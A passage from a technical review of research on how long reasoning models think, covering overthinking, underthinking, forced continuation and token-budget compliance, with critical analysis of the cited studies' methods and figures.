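| 8 | 69.1% | 9.9 points |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.3 points |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

In this data, using fewer samples exaggerates both measures, and both are still falling at 16 samples. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that 16 may not be enough to find the true peak. Their confidence intervals don't account for this bias. The interval for Accuracy Degradation, 8.4 to 9.7 points, reflects variation in the choice of questions and trajectories but treats the 16 answers at each position as fixed.

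Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and the Accuracy Degradation figures follow that pattern almost exactly. If the pattern continued, the figure would approach about 7 points as the number of samples grew. This extrapolation, which the paper doesn't make, suggests that luck in sampling accounts for perhaps 2 of the 9 points.

A better remedy is to use eight of the answers to find the peak and the other eight to measure accuracy there. A position that was merely lucky in the first eight would have no advantage in the other eight. The researchers already have the 16 results for every position, so this wouldn't require running the models again.

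### Stops that only hindsight can find

A second problem is that, even with perfect measurements of accuracy, using the answer key to choose stopping points can exaggerate the harm done by further thinking. Suppose a model wavers between two answers, one of them right, and is equally likely to favour either at any moment. Stopping it at any chosen point gives 50% accuracy, but someone with the answer key who checks four independent moments will find the right answer in at least one of them about 94% of the time. No stopping rule could recover any of that 44-point difference without the key, because nothing distinguishes the moments when the model happens to favour the right answer, even though the difference makes it look as though the model had the answer and then reasoned its way out of it.

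Truncation probing has this problem because it finds the peak by marking the answers and looking back over the whole trajectory. A model partway through its thinking doesn't know which answers are correct and can't see the rest of the trajectory. Guan and colleagues calculate ideal results for different kinds of stopping rule. They accept that these results have the same limit, and present them as reference points rather than rules anyone could deploy.

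Hindsight has a similar effect when it is used to choose between complete runs. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can organize scattered information, includes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra attempted each task three times. Using the reference answer to pick the best run for each task raised the average score by 4.5 points. Methods that didn't use the reference answer captured little of that gain: a majority vote raised the score by 0.5 points, and combining the runs by consensus lowered it by 0.2.

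Some of the stopping points identified in hindsight may be recognizable while the model is still thinking. The ROM experiment described earlier found a change in the hidden state when productive work ended. The gap between peak and final accuracy is best read as an upper limit on how much accuracy a better stopping rule could gain.

### When more thinking turns a right answer wrong

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish overthinking that only wastes tokens from overthinking that leads the model from a right answer to a wrong one. They look for the first point in a trajectory where the model would answer correctly if forced to answer. They call the thinking after that point verbose overthinking if the final answer is also right, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong.

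They tested five image-reasoning models on six sets of questions. At every line break in the thinking, they added the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and had the model fill in a final answer. Stopping at the first point where that answer was correct would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. The abstract gives the largest gain as 21%, but the body of the paper mentions one of 23.3 points. Two text-only models also showed large gains.

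| Model and questions | Accuracy at the model's own stop | Accuracy at the first correct point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The right-hand column counts a question as solved if any of the forced answers was right. Qwen3's thinking on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, so the model had about that many chances to guess the right one of four options. Guessing is less likely to explain a right answer on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But a model may try several candidate answers while thinking, and this test counts the right one even if the model had no particular reason to prefer it.

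Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as the main explanation. Lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, yet harmful overthinking affected 24% of solved free-form questions and only 11% of solved multiple-choice ones. This is evidence against pure guessing, but it isn't decisive, because the two formats contain different questions, and longer thinking on the free-form ones would give the model more chances to reach a right answer along the way.

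Their own attempt at early stopping shows that little of the gain is available without the answer key. They stopped the image models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. This roughly halved the length of the thinking, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%.

They also examined how models lose right answers. For 4,842 harmful trajectories on the image questions, another model compared the thinking up to the last correct point with the full version. It classified the main error as visual (such as miscounting objects), logical (such as drawing a conclusion that the model's own reasoning didn't support) or a calculation error. Most errors were visual or logical, and calculation errors were never the largest category for any combination of model and question set. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web.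 It then changed its answer to herring, although its explanation said that herring would increase.

These categories are useful for describing real changes of mind, but they can't show how many there were. The judging model had to choose the best available category even when the cause was unclear, so a trajectory that had merely passed through a correct answer by luck would also have received a label.

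### Continuing again from the same point

A fairer test is to pick a point without looking at how the trajectory ended, then let the model continue from there several more times. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) did this in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, using DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. They forced an answer every 512 tokens and took the first point within the first 2,048 tokens where the answer was right. They then sampled four new continuations from each of the resulting 379 points.

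Continuing to think lowered average accuracy from 100% to 96.4%. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer. Harmful overthinking was rare here and concentrated in a few problems. In a larger sample of 2,936 trajectories, 100 went from an early right answer to a wrong final one, and ten problems accounted for 40 of those.

Twelve of the 379 original trajectories had ended with a wrong answer. When the researchers continued from the same 12 points again, the model kept the right answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the other points. The model's answers to these questions were unstable, but further thinking, which seemed to have ruined the answer the first time, did no harm in about half of the new attempts.

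The 3.6 points are not the net cost of continuing, because the researchers still used the answer key to choose points where the model was right. At a point where it is wrong, continuing can only help. The condition for stopping to improve accuracy is

chance that the answer now is right > chance that the final answer will be right

and the gain from stopping is the difference between the two. Estimating only the right-hand side isn't enough. Suppose two trajectories each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but a forced answer now would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Stopping gains 25 points in the first case and loses 25 in the second.

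Zhou, Rong and Lin also found that a forced answer can be a poor predictor of the model's final answer. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence into its thinking with a false report of an error and a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let the model keep thinking, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the false correction. A truncation curve would show a collapse in accuracy at these points, but stopping there would usually leave the user with a wrong answer that the model would have corrected.

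Checking more often can also raise the count. In a set of 240 trajectories, checking every 1,024 or 512 tokens found five that went from right to wrong, while checking every 256 tokens found seven. Caldarella and colleagues checked at every line break, which probably contributes to their much higher rates. Difficult questions alone don't explain the gap. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got only 48.8% right on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, yet Zhou, Rong and Lin found that 3.8% of trajectories there went from an early right answer to a wrong final one.

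They then used the answer key to stop each trajectory at its best checkpoint. On MATH-500 problems they had set aside for testing, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each gain amounts to only two more right answers, out of 110 trajectories for the smaller model and 80 for the larger. It also reduced token use by 39%.

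This agrees quite well with the Accuracy Degradation of 2.8 points that Guan and colleagues measured for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. So for competition mathematics, the evidence suggests a lot of surplus thinking and little harm. Guan and colleagues report larger losses on science and programming questions, which Zhou, Rong and Lin didn't test. Sampling new continuations on GPQA would show how much of the 17-point loss measured there is real.

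### What the next thousand tokens add

The average gain from further thinking is easier to measure than the best stopping point on each question. The marginal gain is the change in accuracy from one thinking length to the next, divided by the number of extra tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 60 AIME problems, cutting models off or forcing them to continue so that they thought for set lengths. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model started at 28.2% accuracy with 500 tokens.

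| Increase in thinking tokens | Accuracy after the increase | Gain per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2,000 | 37.8% | 6.4 points |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 46.5% | 4.4 points |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 50.2% | 1.9 points |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 53.8% | 1.8 points |
| 8,000 to 12,000 | 55.8% | 0.5 points |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 54.9% | −0.2 points |

The gains in the last column are calculated from the accuracies. The paper's own list of marginal gains doesn't match its accuracies in three of the six ranges. Its counts of changed answers are a bigger problem. From 1,000 tokens onwards, it lists 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, which would mean 111 more right answers on a set of 60 problems. That is impossible. The fall in accuracy after 12,000 tokens is only about half a problem. The diminishing gains are believable, but the paper is weak evidence that very long thinking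 does harm.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues also found that the best length on MATH-500 was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. These numbers are only a rough guide, given the errors elsewhere in the paper. But if the difference is close to that large, a single limit for all questions would waste tokens on the easy ones or cut the hard ones short.

To check whether forcing the length had caused the decline, they looked at runs in which the model stopped on its own. Accuracy was 71.9% for runs under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% for those over 12,000. This doesn't show that the extra thinking lowered accuracy, because models think longer about harder problems.

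The same effect can make accuracy appear to fall as thinking continues. Suppose four runs are still going at 2,000 tokens, and three of them have the right answer. Two of those three then finish. Accuracy among the remaining runs is now 50% instead of 75%, although no answer has changed. Zhou, Rong and Lin separate this effect from real changes:

change in accuracy among unfinished runs = change within the runs that continue + change due to other runs finishing

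For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished runs fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The runs that continued gained 8.5 points, but the runs that finished were mostly correct, and their removal from the group lowered its accuracy by 16.8 points. The same pattern appeared in all ten of the settings where accuracy among unfinished runs fell, across five models and two more sets of conditions for numerical precision and length. It is therefore worth checking whether a falling curve follows the same runs throughout.

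Studies of other tasks and newer models also find that gains flatten out. *The Reasoning Tax* reports sharply diminishing returns above moderate effort settings in every model family it compares, and accuracy sometimes falls. For GPT-5.6 Terra, *InfoOrgBench* found that high effort used 12% more tokens and changed the average score by −1.0 points, with a confidence interval from −3.0 to +0.7. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), removing about half of the thinking caused no statistically significant change in accuracy on two sets of programming problems, although accuracy was slightly lower in nearly every comparison. A model with its thinking switched off wrote the program from the shortened thinking, so it may have filled in some of the missing work itself.

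*ReasonLab* (2026) tested different thinking budgets on multiple-choice questions. Turning thinking on raised accuracy by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens then added only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four model families. But models don't necessarily think more when given a larger budget. At the medium setting, they used an average of 590 to 1,611 thinking tokens per question, only 7% to 20% of their budget, so the small gains are weak evidence about the effect of thinking eight times as much.

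## Detecting thinking that ends or changes course too soon

Reasoning models often keep thinking after they could have answered correctly, but they also stop or change course too soon. Researchers use the word "underthinking" for three different failures. A model may drop a promising line of thought and start another, stop thinking before it has solved the problem, or answer a hard question without thinking at all. These failures need separate tests. For example, a model that keeps dropping good ideas may write far too much, so you can't detect this failure from the total length of its output.

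### Dropping a promising line of thought

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, coined the term for models that leave a promising approach without working it through. They studied two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on AIME problems, GPQA questions and the hardest level of MATH-500. To find dropped ideas, they divided each response into thoughts, a thought being a stretch of reasoning that follows one approach:

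1. An ordinary language model, Llama-3.3-70B, searched the response for expressions such as "alternatively" that often introduce a new approach.
2. The same model judged whether each expression marked a real change of approach or was only a habit of style. The researchers split the response at the real changes.
3. Two models trained on R1's outputs read each thought along with the problem and the correct answer, and rated their confidence that the thought could lead to that answer.
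4. A thought counted as correct if at least one of them gave the top rating.

The underthinking score uses only wrong responses. Let *T* be the number of tokens in a wrong response and *F* the number up to the end of its first correct thought. If there is no correct thought, *F* equals *T*. For *N* wrong responses,

underthinking score = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 − *F*/*T*)

In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 7,681 tokens containing 25 thoughts and ended with a wrong guess. In its first thought, which ended after 411 tokens, the model had recognized that the problem's equations resembled those of ellipses, which could have led to the answer. The response scores 1 − 411/7,681, or 94.6%. A response with no correct thought scores zero, because the model had no good idea to abandon.

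On the 2024 AIME problems, QwQ-32B-Preview had an underthinking score of 65.0%, compared with 37.0% for R1. R1 was more accurate on all three problem sets but had the higher underthinking score on the other two. Wang and colleagues also report that more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

That last figure depends heavily on the judges. When Wang and colleagues checked them on the final thoughts of 90 AIME responses, the judges accepted about 18% of the thoughts that had led to wrong answers. If such errors were independent, the judges would have a 70% chance of accepting at least one thought in a response with six worthless ones, and a 99% chance in a response with 25. The errors probably aren't independent, and some bad thoughts are easier to reject than others. Still, a long wrong response could get a high underthinking score without containing any good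 ideas. The judges also had the correct answer, which can make an approach look more promising.

Wrong answers on AIME contained about five times as many changes of approach as right ones. Switching may cause errors, or hard problems may simply lead to both. To distinguish these explanations, Wang and colleagues made switching less likely. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, they subtracted 3 from the logits of words such as "alternatively", which reduces a 20% chance of writing the word to about 1%. They averaged the results over 32 responses per problem.

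| Model and questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words per response | Switching words with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| QwQ, GPQA | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ, hardest MATH-500 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, so some switching probably does harm. But the largest gain came where the number of switching words fell least, and R1 gained only one point after losing more than half of its switching words. The number of switches is therefore a poor measure of the damage, and many switches may be sensible decisions to leave an approach that wasn't working.

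### Too long overall, too shallow in each part

The 7,681-token response averaged about 307 tokens per thought. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, an R1 response with 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each. Although such a response is very long, the model may not have pursued any one idea far enough to solve the problem, and it might use a larger token budget only to start another thought.

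The same trajectory can count as both underthinking and harmful overthinking. Suppose a model has a good idea early on, moves to other ideas and ends with a wrong answer. To tell which problem it has, an experimenter can return to the end of the good idea and force the model to answer there, then separately make it continue with that idea. If the forced answer is right, the model should have stopped. If the model reaches the right answer only by continuing, it needed to think more about that idea instead of moving to others.

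Zhang and colleagues built a system that detects when a model drops an idea while it is reasoning. When the model writes a phrase like "Alternatively", a second model rates the abandoned thought from 0 to 1. If the rating is above 0.70, the system deletes the change of approach, adds a sentence encouraging the model to explore the idea thoroughly, and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per problem. The reported gains on the 2024 AIME problems are large but depend on the exact threshold.

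| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 28.9% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 55.5% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 69.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 72.6% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

Zhang and colleagues' results are weak evidence that the system works. Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.69 or 0.71 lowered every model's score by between 7 and 23 points, which is hard to explain for such a small change. At both of those settings, three of the five models did clearly worse than with no intervention. The scores are described as averages over 32 responses per problem, but every score in the last three columns corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30. A single run would produce that pattern, but an average of 32 runs almost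 never would.

In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the model try to finish each thought, which is a more convincing test of whether it was promising. They split responses into thoughts at phrases such as "another approach", and also at paragraph breaks where the entropy of the next-token probabilities was high on both sides, which can reveal a change of approach not marked by such a phrase. They then gave the model the question and a single thought, blocked words such as "wait", "but" and "however", and let it continue to an answer. They counted the thought as promising if the answer was right.

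This test doesn't rely on another model's opinion, but a right answer doesn't prove that the thought helped. The model might have solved the problem from the question alone. Running it on just the question, with the same words blocked, would show how often that happens. Only 12% to 14% of the thoughts passed both this test and a filter for length. So when the model changed approach on these competition problems, it usually wasn't abandoning an idea that it could demonstrably have finished.

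Peng and colleagues trained each model to prefer the successful continuation of a thought over the one it had originally written. Across four models and four sets of mathematics and programming questions, average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points and token use fell by 19% to 35%. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 73.8%, while its responses shortened from 10,087 tokens to 8,225. These results are consistent with the original responses being too long overall while not developing individual thoughts far enough.

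Some of the gain may come from the model finishing more of its answers rather than reasoning better. Peng and colleagues cut off all responses at 14,336 tokens. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 10,895 tokens on AIME, so many of its runs probably hit the limit. A model that writes less will hit it less often.

When Peng and colleagues started two of the models from a wrong first thought, the trained versions recovered more often than the originals, so the training didn't simply make models stick with their first idea. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 20.3% in one model and from 23.5% to 26.6% in the other.

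### Forcing a model past its own stop

The natural way to test whether a model stops thinking too early is to force it to continue. If its accuracy rises, it was stopping too soon, at least on those questions. The gain in the s1 experiments, described earlier, suggests that the model stopped too soon, but it amounts to only two problems.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different ways of making the model continue. Each time, they blocked the end-of-thinking token twice and changed only the text they inserted.

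| Inserted text | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forced continuation | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

On GPQA, the model seems to have stopped too soon when the test inserts "Wait", and too late when it inserts nothing. The differences are small, since two points on GPQA is only four questions, but they show that the result depends on the inserted text as well as the extra thinking. "Wait" suggests that something may be wrong, and "Alternatively" invites a new approach. A gain that appears with several inserted words is better evidence that the model stopped too soon.

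The average can also hide changes in both directions. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the s1 model's published answers and found two AIME problems on which the model switched between right and wrong answers. After one "Wait" it solved only the first problem, and after two it solved only the second. An experimenter should therefore separately count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If both are common, a stopping rule that could distinguish them might help even when the average stays the same.

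Wu also tested four other models. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 77.8% before any forcing, after one "Wait" and after two. However, after the second "Wait" it repeated its previous response word for word in 55.6% of cases. Forcing can lengthen a model's output without making it reason further, so the unchanged score is weak evidence that the model had been stopping at the right time.

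Repeatedly forcing a model to keep thinking can reduce its accuracy. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, kept adding "Wait" to the thinking of three small DeepSeek models. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking increased from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Their curves combine runs they cut short with runs they forced to continue, so a rise at the short end doesn't by itself show that a model had been stopping too soon. The fall is better evidence of harm from repeated forcing, because the longest runs had the most insertions.

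Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a simplified model in which answers are points on a line. Let *d* be the distance between the model's typical answer and the best one, and let *V* be the variance of the model's answers plus the variance of the bell curve that sets the reward. Then

expected reward = e^(−*d*²/(2*V*)) / √(2π*V*)

This is largest when *V* = *d*². A wider spread of answers helps at first if the typical answer is far from the best one, because more answers land near the best one, but any extra spread hurts if the typical answer is already the best. In line with this, when several answers were sampled after each "Wait", their entropy increased. A gain from forcing a model to keep thinking might therefore come from more varied guesses rather than better reasoning. The formula is only an analogy, because an answer to a mathematics problem earns no credit for being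 close to the right number.

The test's limit is clearest in a model that stops very early. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems while cutting off its responses at about 4,000 tokens. When allowed 64,000 tokens on AIME problems, the trained model used about 5,000 on average, while the original used 27,000 and scored 30 points higher. It seems obvious that the trained model was stopping too soon.

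Forcing the model to continue barely detected this. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the model's ending and final answer, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. With the 64,000-token limit, accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that training had both compressed the model's reasoning and taught it to stop early. That may be right, but forcing added only about 2,700 tokens, so the model's reasoning was still much shorter than the original model's.

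So if a model clearly does better when forced to keep thinking, that is good evidence that it stopped too early, but a lack of improvement doesn't show that it stopped at the right time. It also helps to compare the model with a version that thinks longer without being forced, such as the same model before further training or at a higher effort setting.

### Less thinking on harder puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that reasoning models think longer about harder problems only up to a point. The researchers gave five models four kinds of puzzle and varied the size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.

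As the puzzles grew, the models thought for longer. But near the size at which their accuracy collapsed to almost zero, they began to think less, even though most runs were well below the token limit. The drop in thinking was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well such models can use more thinking.

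*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised two main objections to the Apple study. One concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study included such puzzles and marked every response to them as a failure. Short thinking on these unsolvable puzzles is not evidence that a model stopped too soon.

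Lawsen's other objection is that a full list of moves becomes too long to write. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. The limit can't fully explain the failures, because most of the models failed before nine disks, and a solution for eight takes only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models stopped well before the limit, and suggests that they chose to shorten their answers. In one replication, a model wrote that it was leaving out the remaining moves to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. But there were few trials, and writing a well-known program is a different task from tracking hundreds of moves without a mistake.

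*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, and it also used fewer tokens per request. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse but kept using many tokens, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. So failure doesn't always come with lower token use. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It used the most tokens on the puzzles it found hardest, which had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

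The drop in thinking on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles therefore seems real for these models, which are now well behind the best ones. But it may not have been a mistake. If a model has almost no chance of solving a puzzle, more thinking only wastes the user's time and money, and the best response is to stop and say so. These studies can't settle whether the models were right to stop, because they changed the puzzles and the answer format but didn't force the models to continue from where they had stopped.

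### Not thinking at all

In one of their comparisons, Peng and colleagues ended the thinking as soon as it began, which shows how much skipping thinking can hurt performance. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy without | Tokens with thinking | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 93.6% | 1,759 | 289 |
| MATH-500 | 91.4% | 85.2% | 4,724 | 933 |
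| LiveCodeBench | 71.8% | 45.6% | 7,112 | 584 |
| AIME 2024 | 62.1% | 25.8% | 10,895 | 3,504 |

On grade-school problems, skipping the thinking lowered scores by two points and saved 84% of the tokens, a trade many users would accept. On AIME, it lowered scores by 36 points. A model that decides for itself whether to think therefore has to distinguish the questions where skipping is sensible from those where it is a mistake.

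A model that leaves its thinking section empty may also still reason in its answer. Qwen3-32B evidently did most of its reasoning there when it answered AIME problems without thinking. It wrote 9,772 tokens per problem, almost as many as the 10,087 it wrote with thinking, and its accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 64.6%.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), a benchmark by Aggarwal and colleagues, tests for needless thinking on simple questions and insufficient thinking on hard ones. Testing both matters because a model could do well on the first half by never thinking, or on the second by always thinking at length. According to the University of Illinois iSchool's *When More Reasoning is Actually Less* (2025), an overview of research on reasoning length, no model in the benchmark balanced the two optimally. Thinking models spent hundreds of tokens on trivial questions without becoming more accurate,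 while non-thinking models did worse on complex tasks than smaller thinking models.

That compares models that think with models that don't, rather than checking one model's own decisions. A newer model's average gain from thinking doesn't check those decisions either. GPT-5.4's 12.7-point gain in the ReasonLab tests, for example, could come from a minority of questions, with thinking making no difference to the rest. The direct test for a model that chooses when to think is to collect the questions it answered without thinking and run them again with thinking required. If accuracy rises substantially, the model is skipping thinking that its users need.

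## Testing whether a model keeps to a token budget or effort setting

If a model misjudges how much thinking a question needs, the user can try telling it how much to do. Users can do this with four kinds of control, which come with very different guarantees.

| Control | What the user sets | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Requested budget | A number of tokens, stated in the prompt | Nothing beyond what the model has learned to do with such requests |
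| Enforced cap | A number of tokens at which the software halts the thinking or the whole response | A maximum length, but not a finished answer |
| Effort setting | A level such as low or high | A tendency towards less or more thinking |
| Running countdown | A total, with software telling the model how much is left | Accurate information for the model, but no limit |

Only the enforced cap guarantees a length. With the other three, only testing shows what the model does.

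### Measuring the gap between request and result

The usual measure is

adherence error = (tokens used − tokens requested) / tokens requested

The error is the number of tokens used minus the target, divided by the target, so a positive error is an overshoot and a negative one is an undershoot. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured this error for two Qwen models on GSM8K, with prompts that asked each model to keep its thinking under a target. When asked for 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used 433 on average, a 69% overshoot. When asked for 1,024, it used 735, a 28% undershoot.

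| Model | Requested | Used | Adherence error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

The request had some effect on token use, although Verma concludes that it controlled neither token use nor accuracy and that each model tended towards the length the problem needed. Qwen3-8B used 41% fewer tokens when asked for 256 than when asked for 1,024, a much smaller cut than requested, and its accuracy didn't suffer. Between those two requests, each extra token requested produced about 0.39 extra tokens of thinking in Qwen3-8B and 0.22 in the larger model, compared with 1 for a model that hit every target.

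The undershoot isn't really a failure either, because the prompt set a maximum, and a model that can solve the problem in 735 tokens doesn't need to write 289 more. The share of responses that exceed the maximum is more informative. For Qwen3-8B, this share was 82.5% at 256 tokens and 15.7% at 1,024, even though the average response at 1,024 was well within the limit.

It is better to calculate the error for each response and look at the spread than to rely on the average error, because overshoots and undershoots can cancel out. If a user requests 1,000 tokens and half the responses take 500 while the other half take 1,500, the average error is zero although every response missed by 50%.

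### Training a model to comply

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow budgets. They added "Think for *N* tokens" to mathematics problems, drawing *N* at random between 100 and 4,000, and used GRPO with this reward:

reward = *C* − 0.0003 × |*N* − *n*|

Here *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n* is the number of tokens the model generated. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, so a right answer that misses the target usually still scores higher than a wrong answer that hits it. The reward also encourages padding, because a model that solves a problem in 300 tokens loses 0.51 if the request was for 2,000.

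They then trained a second version, L1-Max, which treats *N* as a maximum:

reward = *C* × clip(α(*N* − *n*) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a right answer gets a reward of 0.8 when it is 1,000 tokens under the limit, 0.5 at the limit, 0.2 at 1,000 tokens over, and 0 at about 1,667 or more over. The penalty is gradual because a sudden cut-off would give the model too little to learn from during training.

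On mathematics problems, L1's average length was within about 3% of the requested length. On other subjects the error was 20% to 40%, mostly because the model didn't use up large budgets on questions that needed little thinking. Aggarwal and Welleck calculated these errors from average lengths, so overshoots and undershoots could cancel out. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than the same kind of model using s1's method, which often forced the thinking to end in the middle of a step. L1-Max was also as accurate as a version of the model trained at the same maximum length without budgets.

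The South Korean company Naver has since used the method in a commercial model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact-length reward and 100 with the maximum-length one, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

L1 gives the model its budget once, at the start. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, argue that a model also needs reminders. Their software inserts a special token each time the model has used another eighth of its budget. They taught the model what these tokens mean with worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on this reward:

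reward = 0.7*C* + 0.15*F* + 0.15 × max(1 − γ((*B* − *n*)/*B*)², 0)

*F* is 1 if the response has the right format, *B* is the budget, and γ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for longer ones. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the last term is at its maximum of 0.15 at 4,000 tokens, 0.14 at 3,000, and zero at 5,000 or more. The term therefore penalizes overrunning far more than finishing early.

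Training used budgets of 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens in turn, then a mixture of budgets. The table shows the share of MATH-500 responses that the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended by itself within the budget.

| Budget | After training at 6,000 only | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.0% | 79.8% |
| 4,000 | 67.8% | 95.4% |
| 6,000 | 76.2% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 85.6% | 97.2% |

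The gains at tight budgets are large, although one response in five still exceeded the 2,000-token budget. High compliance at 10,000 tokens is much weaker evidence that the model follows its budget, since many solutions would be that short without one. Sparser reminders worked better. Placing one at each eighth of the budget worked better than placing one every 250 tokens, which worked better than one every 50.

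A model that keeps to a token budget may still fail to solve hard problems within it. On the 2024 AIME problems, Wen and colleagues' model scored 16.3% with 2,000 tokens, compared with 14.8% for the original model. Both scored 28.9% with 10,000 tokens.

### Letting the model set its own budget

Both methods require someone to know a sensible token budget in advance. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead had the model state a budget before solving the problem. The user can then estimate the wait and decide whether it is worth it, or set the budget themselves.

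The reward has several parts. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The model loses 0.4 if its stated budget is longer than the right answer it gave before training; there is no such penalty on questions it had got wrong. The rest depends on how well the length *n* fits the stated budget *b*, given a tolerance α:

- If *n* differs from *b* by more than α*b*, the score is *s*min.
- Otherwise, the score is *s*min + (*s*max − *s*min) × ½(1 + cos(π|*n* − *b*\*| / (2α*b*))).

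A right answer scores between 0.5 and 1, and its best length *b*\* is (1 − α)*b*. Wrong answers score between −0.5 and 0, with a best length of (1 + α)*b*, which encourages longer attempts at problems the model can't yet solve. If the model states a budget *b* of 1,000 tokens and α is 0.2, a right answer earns 1 at 800 tokens, 0.75 at 1,000 and 0.5 at 1,200.

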